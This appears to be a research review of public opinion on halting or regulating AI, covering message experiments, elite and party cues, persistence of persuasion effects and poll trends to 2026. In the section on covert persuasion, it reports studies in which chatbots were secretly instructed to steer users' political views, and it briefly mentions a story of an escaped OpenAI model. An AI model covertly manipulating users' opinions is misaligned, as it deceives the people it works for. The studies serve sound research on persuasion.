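### Losing the benefits

A halt would also delay any benefits the next systems could bring, in medicine for instance, but the evidence on how this argument affects opinion is less consistent. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the article on benefits raised support for development without lowering support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants about ways AI could help the environment, which lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the use of AI.

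The difference may be due to how specific the messages were. The *Science Communication* article covered several subjects, and many readers had probably heard its promises before. A single unfamiliar benefit could give people a new reason not to restrict AI. Bingaman and colleagues likewise suggest that their sentences had small effects partly because they described broad risks and benefits instead of particular ones.

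Both of the larger effects come from settings in which people heard only one side. The benefits argument looks weaker when people hear both. Engagious tested an optimistic script alongside its case for guardrails, and participants disbelieved many of the promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They also didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or make a good tutor for children. But an AI company would presumably have written a better optimistic script.

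*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most voters in a Fox News poll also thought protecting the public should take priority over promoting innovation. In the same poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But "innovation" is abstract, and none of these researchers asked about a loss like a five-year delay to a cancer treatment, which would be a harder test of support for a halt.

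### Long and balanced exposure

Deliberative polls are meant to show what people would think if they had time to hear all sides. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Someone always has to speak first, but participants can return to earlier arguments, which should weaken the advantage an argument gets from its place in the order.

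Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum on AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, so the forum did not measure whether deliberation changes views on halting development. The Program for Public Consultation runs a shorter exercise in which survey respondents weigh arguments on both sides, but the AI policies in its survey all let development continue.

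At the hour-long Harvard event, Kestin raised objections gathered beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The median estimate of the risk still rose from 50% to 70%. That is a rise of one answer category, and the average rose much less.

The format still favoured Soares. He spoke first and could answer each objection, and nobody on stage was there to argue the opposite case. An opponent with equal time might have produced a smaller rise or none. A deliberative poll would also recruit people who would never attend such a talk.

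We therefore still don't know whether long, balanced exposure makes people more or less favourable to a halt. Deliberation could raise support if people start to doubt that regulators can make advanced AI safe, or lower it if they decide a halt would be impossible to enforce. Researchers could find out by running a deliberative poll in which participants choose between a halt and regulation before and after the discussions, while a control group answers both times without deliberating.

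## How far do people follow experts, company leaders and parties?

Few people will spend an hour hearing both sides of the argument about AI. Many will instead look at who wants a halt and who doesn't. Information about who holds a position is called a cue. Someone who knows nothing about AI but trusts the scientists who signed a warning can adopt their conclusion without following their reasoning.

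A cue should have the most influence on people who know little about a subject, because they have few views of their own to weigh against it. They also have to trust the source, and a cue from someone they dislike may push them the other way. Cues should also have more influence when sources agree, since a voter who hears one professor call for a halt and another dismiss the idea learns mainly that professors disagree. The cue also has to reach people. The voters who know least about AI may be the most open to a politician's view of it, but they are also the least likely to have heard it.

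Cues are hard to study because they usually come with arguments. The professors in the Existential Risk Observatory's CNN and CNBC items, for example, explained the danger and also recommended a pause. To isolate a cue's effect, researchers have to give everyone the same argument and vary only who endorses it.

### Learning that experts agree

The best-known theory of expert cues is the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out in 2015 for climate change. It has four steps:

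1. People read that nearly all experts agree that a problem is real.
2. They raise their estimate of how many experts agree.
3. They become more convinced of the problem themselves, and more worried about it.
4. They become more supportive of policies to deal with it.

Only part of the change at each step carries over to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises people's estimate of expert agreement about AI's dangers by 20 points. If a fifth of that carries over to their own belief in the danger, belief rises by 4 points. If half of that carries over to policy, support for a halt rises by 2 points. A researcher would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small.

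Results on climate change are similar. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* involved 10,527 people. The consensus message reduced misperceptions of how far scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader would therefore have a more accurate perception than a randomly chosen non-reader about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The message changed people's own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action.

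The message also worked better on people who had less trust in climate scientists. This doesn't fit well with the idea that cues need a trusted source, but these people also tended to have larger misperceptions, so there was more to correct.

Landrum and Slater describe the model as hotly debated. One weakness is that researchers randomly assign the message but not people's estimates of expert agreement, so a link between those estimates and policy support may have some other cause. The model is also harder to apply to AI, because experts don't agree about extinction the way climate scientists agree about warming. An honest message could report that many experts are worried, but not that nearly all of them expect a catastrophe.

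Researchers have tested the model on AI, but with favourable messages. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, whose plans were recorded in advance. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how far scientists agreed. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness indirectly, through these beliefs and hope. The effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists work together effectively, while the effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted it.

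Support for AI research is nearly the opposite of support for a halt. The experiments suggest that people take some notice of what AI scientists agree on, but a consensus about danger would have to influence them through fear or worry instead of hope. An indirect effect can also exist without a noticeable change in overall support, as the invented example illustrates.

### The extinction statement of 2023

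In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

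The poll can't isolate the effect of the signatures. People may have agreed because the sentence seemed reasonable, and agreeing that something is "a global priority" doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. They could also agree without thinking extinction was likely. Half of the public put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at about 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%. YouGov's 2023 question citing technology leaders can't isolate the leaders' effect either. A better test would show everyone the statement but name the signatories to only a random half.

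The poll measured agreement with a statement about priorities, not support for a halt or regulation. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies, and that some who rejected it might still support action.

The reasons people gave for disagreeing support that warning. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and colleagues analysed written explanations from 342 people who disagreed, out of a new sample of 1,101. An answer could contain several reasons.

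| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others preferred to focus on climate change. Among younger people, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older people. Someone who objects to the comparison might still accept strict rules for AI, or even a pause.

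None of the reasons people commonly gave were about who had signed. The signatories may have mattered little to them, or people may not recognise how a source influences them. Moss adds more generally that stated reasons can be rationalisations. Some of the reasons are also out of date. In 2023, one person dismissed the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation.

### The same message from a scientist or a journalist

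Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's experiment on AI and the environment varied the source and the message separately. Four randomly chosen groups each read good or bad news about AI's environmental effects from a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing.

The content of the message changed people's beliefs far more than its source did. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news raised the belief that AI helps the environment by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist.

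Effects on policy support were smaller. Bad news raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on the same kind of scale. Good news lowered it by 4.2 points, though this was not quite statistically significant. Bad news from a scientist raised support by 7.6 points, which implies that bad news from a journalist raised it by only about 3. However, Brodeur and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two sources on only one of their many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

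This doesn't show that sources never matter. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions carried some scientific authority. Neither source had an obvious political allegiance or anything to gain. A comparison between a scientist and an AI company, or between a Democrat and a Republican, could easily have produced a larger difference. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about environmental rules, which people may judge differently from a halt to AI.

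### Doubts about AI scientists and company leaders

AI scientists start at a disadvantage as messengers. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how American adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The table gives some of the ratings on a five-point scale, where higher is more favourable.

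| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |

People think AI scientists are fairly competent, but don't particularly trust them. People rate them lowest on unintended consequences, which could help a warning about AI as much as hurt it. Someone who already thinks AI scientists create problems they didn't foresee shouldn't need much persuading that AI is dangerous, but might be harder to convince that AI scientists should decide what to do about it.

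Liberals and conservatives rate AI scientists similarly. In February 2025, their ratings differed by 0.28 points, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Conservatives who would ignore a warning from climate scientists may therefore listen to one from AI scientists. However, these ratings came before politicians had argued much about slowing AI down.

Company leaders have a worse reputation. In a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll from the same month in which voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide AI's future. That wording is loaded, and the poll's sponsor was a new organisation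 launched by Alex Bores, whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

People may still believe a warning from a company leader they distrust, because an executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests. But they may also suspect that he is advertising the product's power or wants rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Engagious got a better reception for its script after dropping warnings from company leaders and making other changes.

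People can also agree with executives without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and at least 51% must have wanted this despite having little or no trust in the executives who had just called for a slowdown. Most of that group probably didn't get their view from the executives.

### The president against the executives

Events in autumn 2026 came close to a natural test of political cues. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

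President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within about two days of CEOs calling for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). His allies called the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

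If voters follow their party's leader, Republican support for restricting AI should have fallen. Democratic support might have risen, because nearly all Democrats disapprove of Trump. Either change would widen the gap between the parties.

But many Republicans hadn't received a clear cue. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 42% of Republicans said Trump put innovation first, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. While 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy; 18% disapproved and 42% had no view. AI had also ranked last of 13 issues in the poll that Gold reported, so many voters had little reason to follow the dispute.

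The cues also conflicted. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes how technology companies disagreed over the slowdown. On the right, Musk supported a slowdown, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon wanted the government to act. By early October, Trump was promoting a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted safety principles and independent audits. A Republican who wanted to follow the party could have found support for several positions.

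Opposition from a president may also have less influence when other sources agree with each other. Sustainability Online's *US consumers more likely to support environmental issues* describes research in which Americans were still willing to act, for example by donating money, after learning that scientists and ordinary citizens supported climate solutions that powerful institutions opposed. Climate policy is a much older dispute, though, and people may have started with firmer views.

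### Party gaps before and after September

As a baseline, Democrats and Republicans were mostly two to six points apart on the main safety questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, and not always in the expected direction. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support a formal review of new models before release, by 66% to 64%. Fox News (2026) found a similarly small gap in May when it asked whether protecting the public should come before innovation.

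Several polls after Trump's rejection also reported results by party. *Trump and AI* asked whether voters prioritized safety or innovation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people thought AI's risks were. Labow's poll asked about the pace of development. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October asked about stricter regulation, and the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) gives that poll's results by party.

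| Date in 2026 | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Protecting the public before innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| June | Guardrails over no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| June | Temporary ban over no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| June | Temporary ban over guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | 26% | 18% | 8 |
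| 15–16 September | Safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Early October | Stricter regulation (商傳媒) | 80% | 61% | 19 |

It is unclear whether Trump's post in late September split the parties, because no question was asked in the same words before and after it. The party gaps on regulation and safety were about 5 points before the post, and the last three gaps in the table are around 20. But the two most similar questions, one in May about protecting the public and one in September about safety, had gaps of 6 and 7 points. That September poll took place only a day or two after the post, which may have been too soon for his view to spread.

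The regulation questions fit the theory slightly better. Democratic support was about the same in June (82%) and October (80%), while Republican support was 16 points lower in October. We would see this pattern if Republicans were following Trump. However, the June question made regulation easy to support, because the only alternative was no regulation. In June, 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process, close to the 61% who supported stricter regulation in October.

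Party gaps also vary for reasons unrelated to presidents. The AI Policy Institute's June sample had about 340 Republicans and presumably a similar number of Democrats, so the margin of error on a gap between them is roughly 8 to 10 points. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes another of the institute's polls, in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review process. Support was thus 12 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in one survey and 2 points lower in another, although the same pollster asked nearly the same question.

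Quinnipiac repeated one question about perceived harm. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% did in September. The total was stable, but Democrats and Republicans could still have moved in opposite directions.

The available polls therefore can't show that Trump changed anyone's mind. But 61% of Republicans still wanted stricter regulation three weeks after he had dismissed the need for it, so there was no wholesale shift among them towards leaving AI alone. A third of Republicans also thought his administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

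A survey experiment could directly measure how Trump's position affects people's choice between halting and regulating AI. Researchers would describe both policies to all respondents, tell a random half that Trump opposes a halt, and then ask everyone to choose. Detecting a 10-point effect among Republicans would require about 800 Republican respondents, nearly as many people as most of these polls include in total.

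### Neither party owns the issue yet

Voters can take cues from a party only if they know what it stands for, and on AI they seem not to. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Labow's poll let people reject both parties, and 39% did so, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

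A party cue could still have a strong effect later, because many Republicans have no view of Trump's AI policy and most of them trust him in general. It would probably affect support for a halt more than support for regulation. In June, three months before Trump rejected a slowdown, the parties were already 17 points apart when the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, but only 5 points apart when it was between guardrails and no regulation.

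An international halt may be more divisive still. Amodei and Altman wanted the United States to coordinate with China. In Fox News' May poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred that the United States act independently. The conservative men in Engagious' groups who liked a binding treaty may have been unusual, or they may have liked it because it would bind China. A politician seeking Republican support for a halt would have reason to describe it as a limit on China as well as on American companies.

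## How long does the effect of a message last?

Most experiments on AI messages measure opinion within minutes of exposure, but an election or a vote in Congress may be months away. A warning that makes someone favour a pause does little for a campaign to halt AI if that person returns to their old view within a month.

### Asking the same people again

To measure how much of a message's effect lasts, researchers ask the same participants the same questions again weeks or months later, without repeating the message. Each time, they compare people who saw the message with a control group, then divide the later difference by the initial one. If support for a pause is 10 percentage points higher in the message group at first and 4 points higher a month later, 40% of the effect remains.

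The follow-up survey has to include the control group, because public opinion may have changed since the first survey. The measured effect can therefore disappear even if people keep the view the message gave them. Suppose a warning raises support for a pause from 40% to 50%, and six months of alarming news then raises support in the control group to 50% as well. The measured effect is now zero, although support among people who read the warning is still 50%.

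Drop-out, which affected even the hour-long Harvard event, is a bigger problem. Random drop-out only makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the message affects who comes back. Suppose 100 people read a warning and 50 of them support a pause, compared with 40 of 100 in the control group. A month later nobody has changed their mind, but 20 of the readers who opposed a pause ignore the second survey because the warning annoyed them. Support among the remaining readers is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, so the effect seems to have grown from 10 percentage points to 22.5.

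Researchers can check whether equal shares of each group return for the follow-up, and whether the same kinds of people return in each. They can give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones, or calculate how much the result could change under pessimistic assumptions about who left. They should also recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who returned, so that the immediate and later estimates describe the same sample.

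No published experiment on AI risk or on halting AI seems to have measured persistence in this way. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it examined only short-term effects and calls for studies that follow people over time. Kestin and Soares report no survey after the evening of the Harvard talk. We therefore do not know whether any of the recorded increases in concern or in support for a pause lasted even a week.

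### One month and ten months after a conversation

The best evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's minds about other political topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Both figures include only people who answered both times.

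Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up after a much longer delay. Participants discussed British policies with a chatbot or a human, while a control group chatted with a chatbot about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary survey-takers, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again.

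| Persuader | Immediate effect (points on a 0–100 scale) | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

About 69% of the original participants returned, and those who had talked to a chatbot were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. The chatbot's lead over the humans also remained after checks for drop-out.

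The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but this doesn't show that human persuasion fades faster. If 14% of their effect had also lasted, the remaining 1 point would have been well within the margin of error.

Effects on behaviour may fade even faster. In a separate experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

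Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months can't easily be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. That is a good argument about the 14% of the effect that remained, but some of the 86% that disappeared may have come from such answers.

### Fast loss and a small remainder

If 40% of an effect remains after one month and the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% (0.4^10) remains after ten months. The chatbot's 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.4 points, is about 300 times larger.

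A slower steady loss cannot explain both results either. To leave 14% after ten months, people would have to keep 82% of the effect from one month to the next, about twice the share that remained after one month in the 2025 experiment.

A simple alternative is that 14% of the effect is permanent and the other 86% fades quickly. For 40% of the effect to remain after a month, the temporary part must have fallen from 86% to 26% of the original effect, so about 30% of the temporary part remains after each month.

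| Months after the message | Share left with steady loss | Share left with fast loss and a lasting remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% |

This calculation combines two experiments that used different chatbots and issues, and neither measured the same people at both one month and ten months. The remainder may not be permanent. A loss that slows but never stops would fit the same two figures and leave less than 14% after two years.

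*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a pilot study that questioned people more often. It randomly assigned 4,423 Americans to a chatbot that argued social media is good for mental health or to one that gave both sides. The one-sided chatbot changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and 0.03 after nine weeks. Most of the decline came early, as in the last column of the table. The final estimate is too imprecise to tell whether a small effect remained.

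One question in the pilot asked about banning social media for children under 16. The chatbot made people less likely to agree that heavy use harms the young, but it had no statistically significant effect on support for the ban, even at first. A message about AI could likewise change how dangerous people think AI is without increasing their support for a halt, even at first.

### What would remain of a 15-point rise?

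Support for a six-month pause was 24% before the Observatory's news items and 15 points higher after them. If that rise faded like the chatbots' effects, about 6 points would remain after a month and 2 points after ten months, leaving support at 26%. Given the confidence interval from the ten-month study, the rise remaining after ten months could be anywhere from half a point to 4 points.

This is only an illustration. The chatbots argued about British domestic policies, and opinions on something as unfamiliar as an AI pause may fade faster or slower. A back-and-forth conversation also differs from a single news item. The Observatory had no control group, so the news items may not have caused the whole 15 points. The chatbot studies also measured average agreement, while the Observatory counted people who said "yes".

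A remaining effect of 2 points would also be hard to detect. Researchers who asked a yes-or-no question would need about 7,300 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of finding it. If 69% of participants returned, the study would have to start with more than 10,000 in each group. Asking for people's views before the message as well would reduce these numbers. The cost of such a study may be one reason nobody has run one on AI.

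### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

In their main experiment, reported in November 2026, Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds without their noticing. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do so briefly, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and after another eight weeks a random subset of them had one conversation, inside a survey, with a bot that openly argued against their view.

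Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum on payments of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Drop-out can't explain the gap, because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

Part of the explanation is that the covert message rarely appeared. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered it. Even among people who received the intended argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

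Fading may explain some of the rest. The covert effect was 0.10 among people who had raised a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had within a week. We would expect this pattern if the effect wore off quickly, although people who talk about jobs and money more often may differ in other ways.

Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of 0.36 lasted. If it faded as in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 after ten months. The tenfold gap may therefore come partly from comparing a fresh effect with one that had already faded.

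Survey experiments on AI messages have the same advantages as the open conversation, because participants are paid to read the message and answer at once. A message's effect on the whole public is roughly its immediate effect, times the share of people who take it in, times the share of the effect that remains. If a message immediately raised support by 15 points among people who took it in, 30% of the public did so, and 14% of the effect remained ten months later, national support would then be about 0.6 points higher (15 × 0.30 × 0.14). The 30% is invented and could easily be too high.

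The experiment is weaker evidence about campaigns to halt AI, because campaigners can argue openly and at length but have trouble getting people to listen. Survey experiments can still help campaigners choose between messages if their effects fade at similar rates, but no one has checked this for messages about AI.

### What could make an effect last?

There is little evidence that repeating a message makes its effect last longer. In the covert experiment, people whose usual conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet the effect on them was no larger. These were very small doses, however, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. Repetition could also restore support that has faded, even if it never raises support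 above its first peak. If so, a campaign would do better to spread its advertising over several months than to spend its whole budget in one week.

Thinking actively about a message should make its effect last longer, as it seemed to in Chong and Druckman's experiments. The ten-month study offered a possible test of this theory. Its chatbots sent about 294 words almost instantly, whereas its human debaters typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. People had less time to evaluate the chatbots' messages, so under this theory the chatbots' effect should have faded faster. It didn't seem to, but the estimate for the human debaters is too imprecise for this to be strong evidence against the theory.

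Conversations about conspiracy theories have had more durable effects. The Science Media Centre describes an experiment in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that tailored its arguments to them. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps answering a person's own reasons makes them think harder, or changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in policy opinions. In the social media pilot, participants' beliefs about whether scientists agree that social media is harmful changed by 0.19 standard deviations, and about half of that change remained eight weeks later. A warning about AI might similarly leave people believing that scientists are worried, long after their support for a pause has declined.

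The kind of argument may also affect how long a message lasts. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo study, a chatbot used moral, emotional or narrative arguments about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the changes in attitude lasted a week, but only those produced by narrative arguments lasted longer. If that holds for AI, the story of the escaped OpenAI model may influence people for longer than an abstract argument about extinction.

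A message's effect should also last longer if it gives people a firm first opinion. The Harvard talk is a reason to doubt this, because people who already knew the argument well did not arrive more worried than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found that after the talk, people with less previous familiarity tended to give higher estimates of the risk. A survey a month later could have shown whether those estimates lasted.

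Finally, people may keep a new opinion longer if nobody argues against it. The 14% that remained after ten months reflects everything participants heard in that time, including any opposing arguments. A halt to AI has prominent opponents, so support for it might fade faster than support for a policy that few people discuss, though new AI incidents could revive it. If support for a halt falls mainly among people who hear the argument about China, campaigners would gain more from answering that argument than from repeating their warning.

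## Has support for halting AI grown or shrunk since 2023?

No pollster seems to have asked about a pause or a ban in the same words in both 2023 and 2026, so nobody can say with confidence whether support for halting AI has grown. Pollsters have repeated questions about worry, however, and the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly measured the share of people who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction, which is now nearly five times what it was in December 2022. Several measures of worry have risen in the United States since 2025, but the two longest series show worry only at about its 2023 level.

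On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause. Of these, 41% strongly supported it, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. This question would have been the best starting point for tracking support for a halt over time, but its wording included the statement that technology leaders had "recently signed an open letter", which would mislead anyone who read it in 2026. The Observatory's question about pausing systems more capable than GPT-4 would now describe a different policy even if the wording stayed the same, because in 2023 it concerned future models and now it would cover products that people already use.

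Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Two YouGov series are among the few exceptions it lists, but they cover workers' fear of automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, not support for halting AI. The AI Policy Institute's poll question on choosing between a ban and guardrails could become a useful series, but so far it seems to have only one result, from June 2026.

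### Trends built from different polls

The apparent trend in support for a halt depends on which polls are compared. Support appears to rise by 16 points from Elsey and Moss's 51% in 2023 to Verasight's 67% in 2025, but to fall by 48 points from YouGov's 69% to the 21% who preferred a ban to guardrails in 2026. All four figures are accurate, but they differ largely because the polls asked different questions.

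YouGov's 69% and Verasight's 67% are the most comparable results, because both questions asked about a pause by itself and mentioned prominent supporters. They are weak evidence that support had not fallen sharply by mid-2025.

Much smaller differences between questions can also create a false trend. In a poll on 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and got 65%. The table compares these polls with Labow's poll and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

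| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these | Too fast, among those who chose an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Among people who chose one of the three answers in YouGov's two polls, support for halting AI rose three points in three weeks, which is small enough to be chance. Support among all respondents fell six points, but the polls differed in how many people chose an answer. Everyone in the first poll did, while 12% in the second did not, presumably because they could say they were unsure.

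Pew's 63% and Labow's 64% seem to show that opinion was stable between February and September, but their figures in the last column differ by 10 points. That column isn't a proper correction, because unsure people might not divide like everyone else if a pollster pressed them, but it does show that the polls can't be joined into a series. The 64% can't establish a trend either, since Labow gives no earlier result for the same question. Questions about pace also differ in what they cover. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, reports that six in ten voters in a Fox News poll thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, which someone could believe without objecting to its development.

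### Worry since 2023

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* gives the results for 2022 and 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers to a yearly question about whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives. YouGov (2025) has tracked several questions over shorter periods.

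| Repeated question | Results |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
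| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| Workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI (YouGov) | 35% (July 2023), 35% (March 2024), 34% (August 2024), 35% (June 2025) |

Worry about AI rose by 14 points in Pew's polls in the eight months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's polls, it fell to a low point in 2025 and then recovered, so a series that starts that year may exaggerate the long-run growth in worry. YouGov's polls on the end of the human race support this. Concern was 46% in April 2023 and only 43% after the rise in 2025, on what appears to be the same question.

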